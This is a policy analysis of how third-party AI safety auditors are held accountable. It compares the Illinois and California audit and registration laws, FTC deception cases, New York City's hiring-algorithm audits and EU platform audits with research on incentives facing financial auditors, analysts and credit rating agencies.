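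The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains this duty. That section also covers reports on new models and false statements about risk. The audit doesn't cover deadlines for reporting safety incidents or protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. The framework must address ten topics, but the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer that sets them too high could get a clean report by keeping to them.

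The developer chooses and pays the auditor, subject to four rules:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of leading models.
- It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other.
- Payment may not depend on the audit's results.

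The rule on standards assumes established standards, which AI auditing doesn't yet have. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, complained that under Illinois's AI accountability bill, private firms would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

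The Act's conflict-of-interest rules are narrow. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and if courts read it to mean ownership, a firm could sell a developer consulting services worth ten times the audit fee and still qualify to audit it. The firm must disclose its staff's conflicts in the report, but the Act doesn't specify which conflicts are disqualifying. It also sets no limit on how many years the same auditor may serve.

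The auditor has better access than most AI auditors have had so far. It is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may still require the auditor to read them on site, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect valuable secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few records of its own.

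The auditor must state in the report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must describe the auditor's methods and name the staff involved, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

Illinois enacted its AI safety law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer may comply with a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

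### Duties without penalties

The Act gives the auditor several duties but sets no penalty for neglecting them. Its main penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. They face up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. No provision fines an auditor for a false report, bars it from future audits or lets officials inspect its work. The Act also creates no right for private citizens to sue over violations.

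The attorney general could still argue that a developer never had the independent audit the law requires if its auditor turned out to be incompetent or to own shares in the developer. This gives developers some reason to check an auditor's qualifications. But a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the Act covers. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate a single audit of moderate depth would cost, so a good audit could cost a developer more than a first fine.

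In the reporting condition, S (the cost to the auditor of an official sanction) is zero under this Act. The Act leaves W almost unchanged, because the developer can hire a different auditor the following year. The rule against paying by results doesn't change that.

The Act preserves duties and remedies under other laws. An Illinois auditor that signed a false report could face a claim for consumer fraud or negligence, though negligence claims are difficult.

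### What Illinois officials can see

Lawyers describe the state's access to audit reports differently. Crowell & Moring writes that the developer must give officials a copy on request, and Cooley, another law firm, writes that it must provide "the audit report". Neither mentions redactions there. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 813* (2026), also refers to access to audit reports without qualification. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the state receives the redacted report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full one.

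The statute supports DLA Piper's reading. The developer must send a redacted copy of the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access, they get the report "with redactions". The developer may make the same redactions for them as for the public, which are those necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law.

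The bill's history makes the answer clearer. An earlier amendment would have given officials nearly everything. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, replaced that wording, and the final Act kept the change.

| Audit clause | Earlier amendment | Amendment of 19 May, kept in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence |
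| Financial ties | No rule | Neither side may have an interest in the other |
| Payment by results | No rule | Banned |
| Redactions when officials ask for the report | Only those that federal law requires | All those allowed in the public version |

The same amendment that made the auditor more independent also left officials less informed. The Daily Herald reports that the later changes were made in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and the advocacy group Secure AI.

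The Act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general, but this exemption doesn't give either of them a right to obtain one. Legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes hold an unredacted report, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or had to produce it in a lawsuit.

The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, so it should exist if a case reaches court. The attorney general could also challenge a redaction as unnecessary. But officials need a reason for suspicion before they bring a case or challenge a redaction, and the redaction may have removed the information that would give them one. The auditor would know what was removed, but the Act gives it no right to contest a redaction or give the full report to the state. The whistleblower section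 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents and doesn't mention outside auditors.

### The audit clauses that California lost

California nearly adopted stronger rules. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits from 2026 and given the attorney general the unredacted report on request. It would also have exempted the report from public-records requests, so that officials could read it without making trade secrets public.

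SB 1047 would also have penalized auditors for knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports. The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. An auditor that broke the bill's other audit rules would have faced the same penalties only if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

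If a $50,000 penalty had been the only consequence, an auditor could have profited by lying to keep a $1 million contract, even if it was certain to be caught. But an official finding of deliberate misrepresentation would probably have cost it much more than the penalty in lost clients. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them.

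The next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 without an audit requirement. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Opponents of compulsory audits have sometimes complained that auditors are unaccountable. In a letter against another California bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups argued that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct. That is a good argument for regulating auditors, but it also suits companies that would prefer not to be audited. California has now done roughly the reverse of Illinois. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes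 First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, California auditors will have to register from 2029 and can lose their registration, but no developer has to hire one.

### Deceptive certification and the TRUSTe case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against some auditors without an AI-specific law because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the speaker meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed.

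In 2014 the FTC used this power against TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every certified site each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped. The settlement order also barred it from misrepresenting its certification process, and any breach could bring civil penalties.

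The second part of the complaint concerned sites that TRUSTe went on certifying after it became a for-profit company in 2008, even though their privacy policies still described it as a non-profit. The FTC held TRUSTe responsible for giving its clients the means to mislead people, although one commissioner dissented on this point. AI developers often summarise an auditor's findings in their own announcements, and an auditor that supplied misleading words for such a summary might be liable under the same theory, even where *Janus* would protect it from shareholder lawsuits.

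Suppose a commercial AI auditor advertises that it retests every certified model after each major update, but tests only eight of a developer's 20 updates. The FTC could bring a case like the one against TRUSTe with little more than the advertisement and the test logs. It wouldn't have to show that any of the 12 untested updates was dangerous, or attribute any harm to the auditor, which is the main difficulty in relying on reputation or private lawsuits. A case would be nearly as easy to bring against an auditor that called itself independent while secretly holding a stake in its client.

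An auditor's conclusion is much harder to challenge. If the auditor ran every test it promised and then wrote that the safeguards were adequate, it has given an opinion, and the FTC would have to show that the auditor didn't believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. The FTC's endorsement guides help a little, since under them an expert's endorsement should rest on testing at least as extensive as other experts would normally need to support it. But the guides aren't binding law, and AI auditors haven't agreed on how much testing is enough.

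The money at risk is also limited. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its most common way of recovering money directly in court. The FTC can still seek refunds for dishonest or fraudulent conduct, but only through a slower process. An auditor's owners can't count on avoiding payment by closing the firm, though, because individuals sometimes have to pay too. When the FTC settled with ControlScan, another seller of website seals, in 2010, the company's founder had to give up $102,000.

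The biggest gap is that the FTC Act covers only organisations that operate for their own or their members' profit. It covers Accenture, but probably not METR and Transluce, which are genuine non-profits. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' consumer laws, some of which cover more organisations. In Illinois, a court can order a penalty of up to $50,000, or that amount for each violation if there was intent to defraud. But these laws may not cover an unpaid non-profit that publishes research, because it isn't obviously selling anything to consumers.

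The FTC hasn't brought a case of this kind against an AI safety auditor. Its 2026 inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI concern the developers' own conduct.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City required audits of some AI systems before Illinois did. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results.

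The auditor calculates "impact ratios" by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the women's impact ratio is 28 divided by 40, or 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although it may then face claims under ordinary discrimination law. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also can't have a financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor, or an employment relationship with either during the audit.

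In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues reported that investigators had checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell whether a company is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it didn't clearly define an independent auditor.

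The New York State Comptroller published an official review of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. Complaints were bound to be a poor way to find violations, because few rejected applicants would know that software had scored them.

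All of this enforcement concerned employers, and the city does not appear to have sanctioned any auditor. Penalties of up to $1,500 per violation apply to any "person" who breaks the law, but its duties fall on employers and employment agencies. A second auditor with the same data could verify an impact ratio in an afternoon, which is far easier than repeating an AI safety audit, but nobody is responsible for doing so.

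### Platform audits in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act has the most developed rules of this kind. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they meet their duties under the Act, which include assessing risks such as the spread of illegal content.

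The independence rules in the EU's Digital Services Act go further than those in Illinois. For 12 months before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters it audits. It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must not obstruct the auditor or unduly influence it. The platform may remove confidential information from the public report, but it must send the complete version, with its reasons for each removal, to the European Commission and the national regulator, while Illinois officials have no comparable right to the complete report.

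Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, which platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist company, audited Wikipedia. EY also audits the financial accounts of Google's parent company and Meta. The rule on other services doesn't prevent this, because platform audits don't cover financial accounts. EY therefore risked losing more than the platform work if it upset either client. Even so, auditors in the first round gave several large platforms negative opinions, so the fear of losing business didn't stop them from criticizing clients.

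The Commission treats the audits as one source of evidence and decides for itself whether a platform complies. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before any audit was due, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 over its blue verification badges, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to data. A clean audit doesn't protect a platform from such an investigation, so a platform gains less by choosing a lenient auditor.

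Unlike the Illinois law, the Digital Services Act also applies directly to auditors. When the Commission suspects an infringement, it can demand information from the organisation that audited the platform. If the auditor intentionally or negligently gives a false or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover. For a firm with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $500 million.

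The Commission does not appear to have fined an auditor under this power. The fine applies only to misleading the regulator, so a firm that carried out a shallow audit and described it truthfully when the Commission asked could not be fined.

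## Comparing the pressures on financial gatekeepers

An American audit firm that approves false accounts can lose clients, face a class action and fail an inspection. Because firms face all three threats at once, it is hard to tell which one makes them careful. Researchers have therefore looked for places where one threat is missing and times when one suddenly changed.

### What investors pay for in a large auditor

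Khurana and Raman (2004), in *Litigation risk and the financial reporting credibility of big 4*, compared the United States with Australia, Canada and the UK between 1990 and 1999. The four countries have similar economies and the same large accounting firms, but investors sue auditors far more readily in the United States. Khurana and Raman estimated each company's cost of equity, the yearly return investors demand for holding its shares, which should be lower when investors trust the company's accounts.

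Of the four countries, only in the United States did companies with a large auditor have a lower cost of equity. If investors trusted the large firms because of their brand, the cost should have been lower in all four. Khurana and Raman concluded that investors think more highly of the large firms' audits because of the firms' exposure to lawsuits rather than their concern for the brand.

But investors may value a large auditor because it can afford to compensate them if the accounts are false. Researchers call this the insurance hypothesis. It predicts the same American result even if large firms' audits are no better than anyone else's. So the four-country comparison is good evidence that investors care about lawsuits, but weaker evidence that lawsuits make auditors more honest.

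Later research found that companies outside the United States also benefit from having a large auditor. El Ghoul, Guedhami and Pittman (2016), in *Cross-country evidence on the importance of Big Four auditors to equity pricing*, studied listed companies in 37 countries. Companies with a Big Four auditor had a cost of equity 0.55 percentage points lower than other companies in the United States, and 0.23 points lower elsewhere. For a company with $1 billion of equity, that is a saving of $5.5 million a year in the United States and $2.3 million elsewhere. The benefit was also larger in countries with better institutions for investor protection and disclosure, so the courts are probably only part of the explanation.

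The Australian result is in dispute. Azizkhani, Monroe and Shailer (2010), in *The value of Big 4 audits in Australia*, found that a large auditor did lower the cost of equity there until 2001, but that the benefit disappeared around the audit failures of 2001 and 2002. Australia capped auditors' liability only later, so a loss of insurance can't explain the timing, and investors apparently thought less of the audits.

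Large audit firms attract different clients than smaller firms do, which complicates every comparison of their audit quality. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017) describe a prominent challenge to the belief that large firms do better audits. When researchers matched each large firm's clients with similar clients of smaller firms, the difference in quality seemed to vanish.

### Scandals where investors rarely sue

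If reputation matters by itself, a scandal should hurt an auditor even where lawsuits pose little threat. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examines KPMG's German firm after an accounting scandal at its client ComROAD, a technology company. German law limited the damages that shareholders could recover from an auditor, but shares in KPMG's clients still fell by about 3% more than expected around the time of the news. The fall was larger for companies with a greater need for a credible audit.

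More clients than usual left KPMG that year, most of them small companies that, like ComROAD, had recently gone public. This might be a reputation effect, but KPMG may also have dropped clients that looked risky. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) raise this objection in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* and offer a case from Japan that largely avoids it.

ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, audited about 470 listed companies. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, overstated its income by around 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years, and three of the firm's auditors pleaded guilty to helping. Japanese investors rarely sued auditors, so fear of lawsuits and hope of compensation can explain little of what happened next.

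The fraud emerged in 2004, and prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices in July 2005, but the firm's count of listed clients fell only from 471 to 469 between one financial year and the next. In May 2006 the Japanese regulator suspended the firm's audit work for two months, starting that July. By the following year's count, ChuoAoyama and its two successor firms had 362 listed clients between them. About 24% of ChuoAoyama's clients changed auditors that year, compared with a usual rate of around 1% at the other large firms.

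The clients responded to the suspension in different ways:

- 99 went without an auditor for two months and then returned.
- 199 hired a temporary auditor and then returned.
- 155 moved to a new auditor permanently, including about 50 that chose Aarata, a smaller firm that PwC had set up to do better work.

Larger companies and those with more room to grow were more likely to leave, as one would expect if they needed investors to trust their accounts. Companies whose president or chairman was a major shareholder were more likely to stay. Because Japanese partners sign audit reports by name, Skinner and Srinivasan could also check whether clients had simply followed their usual partners to another firm. Among the clients that left for firms outside the PwC network in 2006, none kept a signing partner, so they seem to have wanted different auditors. A year later, PwC closed the rest of ChuoAoyama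 after another scandal, and its remaining clients had to find a new firm. Between 27% and 53% of them kept at least one signing partner, depending on which group of rival firms they joined.

Share prices give weaker support. Shares in ChuoAoyama's clients returned about 0.15% a day less than expected around eleven events in the affair, a difference barely larger than chance could explain. The news came out over two years, which makes any effect hard to detect. However, Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found a significant fall in the share prices of the same firm's clients.

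These results are compatible with Khurana and Raman's. Their four-country study measured what investors pay for a large auditor in ordinary times, while the German and Japanese studies examined what happens after a scandal. An auditor's brand may add little to a client's share price in ordinary times, but the auditor may still lose many clients once that brand is damaged.

The Japanese case doesn't completely isolate the effect of reputation, however, because it removes lawsuits but not the regulator. Clients began leaving in large numbers only after the regulator acted. Every client learned from the suspension how bad the problem was. The suspension also made leaving easier, because the law required companies to have an auditor at all times and many were already looking for a temporary one. Arthur Andersen's clients had also mostly waited for the state to act, but Andersen's indictment threatened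 its survival, whereas most people expected ChuoAoyama to reopen in September. ChuoAoyama's clients therefore had a real choice, and about two thirds of them went back.

### Share offerings and their underwriters

An auditor's legal risk varies even within the United States. It is highest when a client is about to sell shares to the public, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over the offering without having to prove fault. In suits over later annual accounts, investors usually have to prove fraud.

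*Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) compared accruals and audit fees before and after companies' share offerings. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as a sale for which the customer hasn't paid, and managers who want to inflate profits often do so through them. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong motive to inflate its profits, yet accruals were negative before the offering and higher after it. Audit fees were higher before the offering, and much of the difference was associated with the auditor's legal exposure under the 1933 Act.

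Auditors therefore seem stricter when investors can sue them more easily. The comparison has weaknesses, since an offering requires extra work whatever the legal risk, and a company that has just raised money may expand quickly and make more sales on credit. Low accruals may also reflect excessive caution, because an auditor that makes a healthy company understate its profits reduces its own legal risk without making the accounts more accurate.

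Section 11 also covers underwriters, the banks that buy new shares from a company and resell them to investors. An underwriter can be liable for the whole registration statement, but it has a due-diligence defence. To use that defence for most of the document, it must show that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the contents were true. For the parts that an expert has certified, including audited accounts, it need only show that it had no reasonable grounds to think them false.

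The lower standard for audited accounts makes sense, because an underwriter can't redo an audit. But it tempts the underwriter to rely on the auditor while the auditor relies on the company's managers. In 2004, in the litigation over WorldCom's collapse two years earlier, a federal judge held that underwriters can't rely on audited accounts if they ignore warning signs. The banks that had sold WorldCom's bonds eventually paid about $6 billion to settle.

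Underwriters can also protect themselves without giving investors better information. Hanley and Hoberg (2009) describe a theory that underwriters set low prices for new shares partly to avoid lawsuits, because investors can claim for a fall below the offer price. If a share falls to $12, a buyer who paid $20 can claim up to $8, but one who paid $16 can claim only up to $4, even if the prospectus is equally misleading.

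Gatekeepers can also charge risky clients more. *The Quality of Financial Reporting Around Initial Public Offerings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that companies that later had to correct the accounts they went public with had paid higher fees to both their underwriters and their auditors than other companies going public. The underwriters had apparently sensed the risk and charged for it instead of refusing the business. *IPO Gatekeeper Liability* (2025) calls gatekeeping driven by norms and reputation a success and gatekeeper liability a failure. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the low accruals before an offering, unless the threat of a lawsuit changes auditors' behaviour even though investors seldom win much from them.

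### Coffee's explanation of the 1990s

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known explanation of why so many gatekeepers failed in the years before Enron's collapse. He argued that during the 1990s they came to risk less and gain more by approving false accounts.

Auditors came to fear lawsuits less because the Supreme Court shortened the time investors had to sue in 1991, and the *Central Bank* ruling and the 1995 reform then restricted investors' claims further. Meanwhile, accounting firms were selling more consulting to the companies they audited. Coffee saw that this gave clients a discreet way to put pressure on their auditors. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it, and investors may ask why, but it can cancel a consulting contract without telling anyone outside.

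Coffee argues that, in the reporting condition, pL × L (the expected cost of liability) fell while W (the business lost by reporting) rose. To use invented figures, suppose an auditor that hides a problem has a 4% chance of paying $50 million, for an expected cost of $2 million, and would lose $1 million of business by reporting it. The auditor does better by reporting. If the chance of paying drops to 2.5% and the business at stake grows to $1.5 million, the expected cost of hiding the problem is only $1.25 million, so the auditor does better by hiding it. With only one of these changes, it would still do better by reporting.

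Some evidence supports the legal half of the argument. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2009), in *Litigation reform, accounting discretion, and the cost of equity*, linked the 1995 law to greater use of accounting discretion by companies with large auditors. Investors regarded this increase as basically opportunistic and demanded a higher return.

A serious objection is that the number of accounting scandals depends on how many companies try to mislead investors as well as on how many attempts auditors stop. In the 1990s American companies began to pay executives much more in share options, so executives had much more to gain from a high share price. Suppose auditors stop 80% of attempts to publish false accounts. If 50 companies try, ten succeed, and if 150 try, 30 succeed. Scandals triple although auditors are as strict as before. Coffee recognised the effect of executive pay, but that effect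 means a wave of scandals can't by itself show that gatekeepers became more compliant.

*The Riskiness of Large Audit Firm Client Portfolios* (2004) tested the related prediction that large firms, if they had become less afraid of lawsuits, might compete for risky clients they would once have refused. The riskiness of their clients did respond to changes in liability rules. But the large firms' share of the financially riskiest companies grew more slowly than their share of the whole market, and the study found no systematic "race to the bottom". Coffee was probably right that the incentives changed, but the size of the effect on auditors' conduct is uncertain.

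### Separating analysts from bankers

A different remedy follows from each half of Coffee's argument, and American officials have tried both. With securities analysts, they focused on reducing what analysts gained by acquiescing.

Analysts at investment banks publish recommendations to buy or sell shares. In the 1990s, many covered companies whose share offerings their own bank hoped to underwrite, and their pay could depend on the banking business they helped win. Investors rarely won lawsuits over bad recommendations, because a recommendation was an opinion. But the analysts' emails showed that some privately despised shares they were recommending.

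In 2003 ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in a settlement with the SEC, New York's attorney general and other regulators. The restrictions mattered more than the money. The banks could no longer tie analysts' pay to investment banking revenue or bring analysts to pitches for investment banking business. Research departments and bankers had to report to different managers. The banks also had to spend more than $400 million over five years on research from independent firms and offer it to their customers.

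These restrictions reduced W for analysts, much as central payment did for auditors in Gujarat, because bankers could no longer openly punish a harsh recommendation. But analysts still worked for the bank and knew what kept it profitable. The settlement also weakened investment banking as the main source of funding for analysts' research.

### How liability can produce too much caution

With credit rating agencies, Congress concentrated on penalties. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue an agency for fraud. An investor now had to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation, not that it had knowingly or recklessly given a false rating. The act also gave the SEC more power to punish agencies for inaccurate ratings.

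Rating agencies face these penalties for ratings that prove too high. An agency can expect lawsuits and an investigation if a company it rated highly later defaults, but hardly anyone complains if a company it gave a low rating survives.

Suppose a gatekeeper issues a warning whenever the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

q × M > (1 − q) × F

A gatekeeper believes there is a probability q that a problem is real. Missing a real problem would cost it M, and a false alarm would cost it F, so it warns whenever q is higher than F ÷ (M + F). If both mistakes cost $1 million, it warns when a problem is more likely than not. If a new law raises the cost of missing a problem to $9 million, it warns whenever q is above 10%.

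Lowering the gatekeeper's threshold for a warning from 50% to 10% changes what its verdicts mean, even though it has no new information. If its estimates of the chance of a problem are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average chance of a real problem behind a warning falls from 75% to 55%. A clean verdict becomes more reassuring, because the average chance of a problem behind it falls from 25% to 5%. The new threshold is right if missing a real problem harms society nine times as much as a false alarm, and too cautious if the ratio is lower.

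Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, looked for this pattern in 26,625 rating announcements for American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. Controlling for each company's condition, they found that ratings became lower and less informative after the Act passed.

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a rating below investment grade, other things equal | 1 | 1.19 |
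| Odds of a false warning, other things equal | 1 | 1.84 |
| Average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in the company's share price after a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

A false warning here is a rating below investment grade for a bond that doesn't default within a year. Defaults are so rare that almost every low rating counts as a false warning, so the second row adds less evidence to the first than it seems to. The price reactions are stronger evidence. Investors responded less to downgrades, as we would expect if agencies were downgrading companies partly to protect themselves. Upgrades became no more informative, which is evidence against the idea that the threat of lawsuits made agencies do better research.

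All four effects were stronger in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had little business. Dimitrov and his co-authors reason that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more future profit to protect there. On this reading, liability made the agencies cautious by making them worry more about their reputation. But this reasoning depends on Becker and Milbourn's finding that competition from Fitch lowered the quality of ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang could not reproduce that finding with stronger controls.

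The results could have other explanations. In the raw figures, ratings improved after the Act and false warnings became less common, because the economy was recovering from the financial crisis. Ratings look lower and false warnings more common only after the figures are adjusted for companies' stronger finances. The researchers ran the same test around the 2001 recession and again found lower ratings and more false warnings, but they did not find the difference between industries or the weaker share-price reaction to downgrades.

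At the same time, the Act ended an exemption that had let companies give rating agencies confidential information they could not selectively share with investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that companies then gave agencies less bad news, which delayed downgrades. A late downgrade gives investors little information, whether or not the agency fears a lawsuit. The Act also required regulators to stop writing ratings into their rules. *The Game Changer* finds that companies afterwards had less use for a third rating and that these ratings moved bond prices less.

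*The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of American state governments, unlike some other ratings, became higher and more stable after the Act, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades. A general fear of being sued for optimistic ratings should have pushed them lower.

Over-caution is a plausible result of one-sided penalties, but the ratings data don't prove it. If it did happen, companies bore some of the harm. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar companies that had no rating.

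Rating agencies reacted more clearly to another part of the Act, which made them liable as experts under section 11 if their ratings appeared in a registration statement. They refused to let their ratings be used there, and the market for asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans) froze. The SEC then suspended the requirement that registration statements for those securities include ratings. Gatekeepers facing a liability they can't control may stop giving verdicts, which deprives the public of information, as a dishonest verdict also would.

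### The four pressures side by side

Evidence from finance and certification suggests that the pressures differ in speed and direction as well as strength. The last column of the table below is inference, because nobody has yet tested these pressures on AI auditors.

| Pressure | Who triggers it | What they must observe | Delay | Size | Likely direction of error | Which conditions hold for AI auditors (inference) |
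|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The audited company | A draft report, or an awkward question | Days or weeks | The client's share of the auditor's income, or all its access | Too lenient | Nearly all: developers are few, usually choose the auditor and control access |
| Reputation | Other clients, investors and customers | A public failure and a link to the audit | Weeks to years, often until officials act | About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients; possibly the whole firm | Usually stricter; too lenient if clients value leniency | Few: buyers can't judge audits, and developers have few alternatives. Well-known auditors have more to lose |
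| Private lawsuits | Investors, customers or injured people | A loss, a link to the audit and usually evidence of fault | Years, and nearly 16 in the breast implant case | About 1% of audit fees in American shareholder settlements; occasionally ruinous | Too cautious, too narrow or no verdict at all | Few: courts haven't settled the auditor's duties, standards are missing and small auditors can't pay much |
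| Regulators | Inspectors, enforcement staff or prosecutors | The auditor's files, or a broken rule | Months to several years | From a small fine to closure | Stricter, with too much attention to paperwork | Very few: some laws against deception apply, but no inspector reviews the audits |

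## Rules for registering and licensing AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they do certain kinds of audit, and SB 813 lets them apply for official recognition as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and no inspector reviews AI audits yet.

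### Compulsory registration

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California to be registered. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A firm that checked whether OpenAI follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 would have to register. Transluce's study of OpenAI's models probably wouldn't count, because it doesn't check legal compliance. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 probably wouldn't count either, since "state law" in a California statute normally means California's. AB 1405 therefore leaves out most of the work that AI auditors now do for frontier developers (the makers of the most advanced models).

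To register, an auditor must pay an annual fee and supply information about itself. According to Mondaq, this includes its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. It must also report important changes within 90 days and print its registration number on its advertisements. These requirements don't test whether the auditor can find a dangerous flaw. An auditor with poor methods can register if it describes them accurately, and customers who see the registration number may assume that the state has checked more than it has.

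Each audit report must set out the audit's scope, results, supporting documents and limits, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must also sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the Act. That statement could matter in court, because proving that a specific signed claim was false is easier than proving that a conclusion was careless.

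California's conflict-of-interest rules are broader than those in Illinois, which cover only financial interests and payment by results. A California auditor may not do a covered audit if any financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. For example, if Accenture wanted to check Anthropic's compliance with SB 53, it would have to show that their shared business group doesn't impair its judgment. The word "reasonably" is open to much dispute, but the Act evidently doesn't treat an ordinary audit fee as disqualifying.

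Legislators weakened one of these rules before passing the bill. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final Act forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start job talks as soon as their work on it ends. The hope of a job can influence an audit well before any talks begin, as it did when a PCAOB employee leaked inspection plans to KPMG.

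Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which is three years longer than American law requires of listed companies' auditors. The Act creates no routine inspections like the PCAOB's. Individuals can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority.

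This arrangement depends on complaints. The Act requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company, which is unlikely to complain that an audit was too lenient. The auditor's employees are the most likely to complain, and the Act forbids auditors from obstructing or punishing certain kinds of whistleblowing. New York City's hiring-algorithm law is a discouraging precedent, since hardly anyone complained under it.

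Removal from the register would ruin a firm that earned most of its income from covered audits. METR would lose much less, at least directly, because most of its current work is something other than covered audits.

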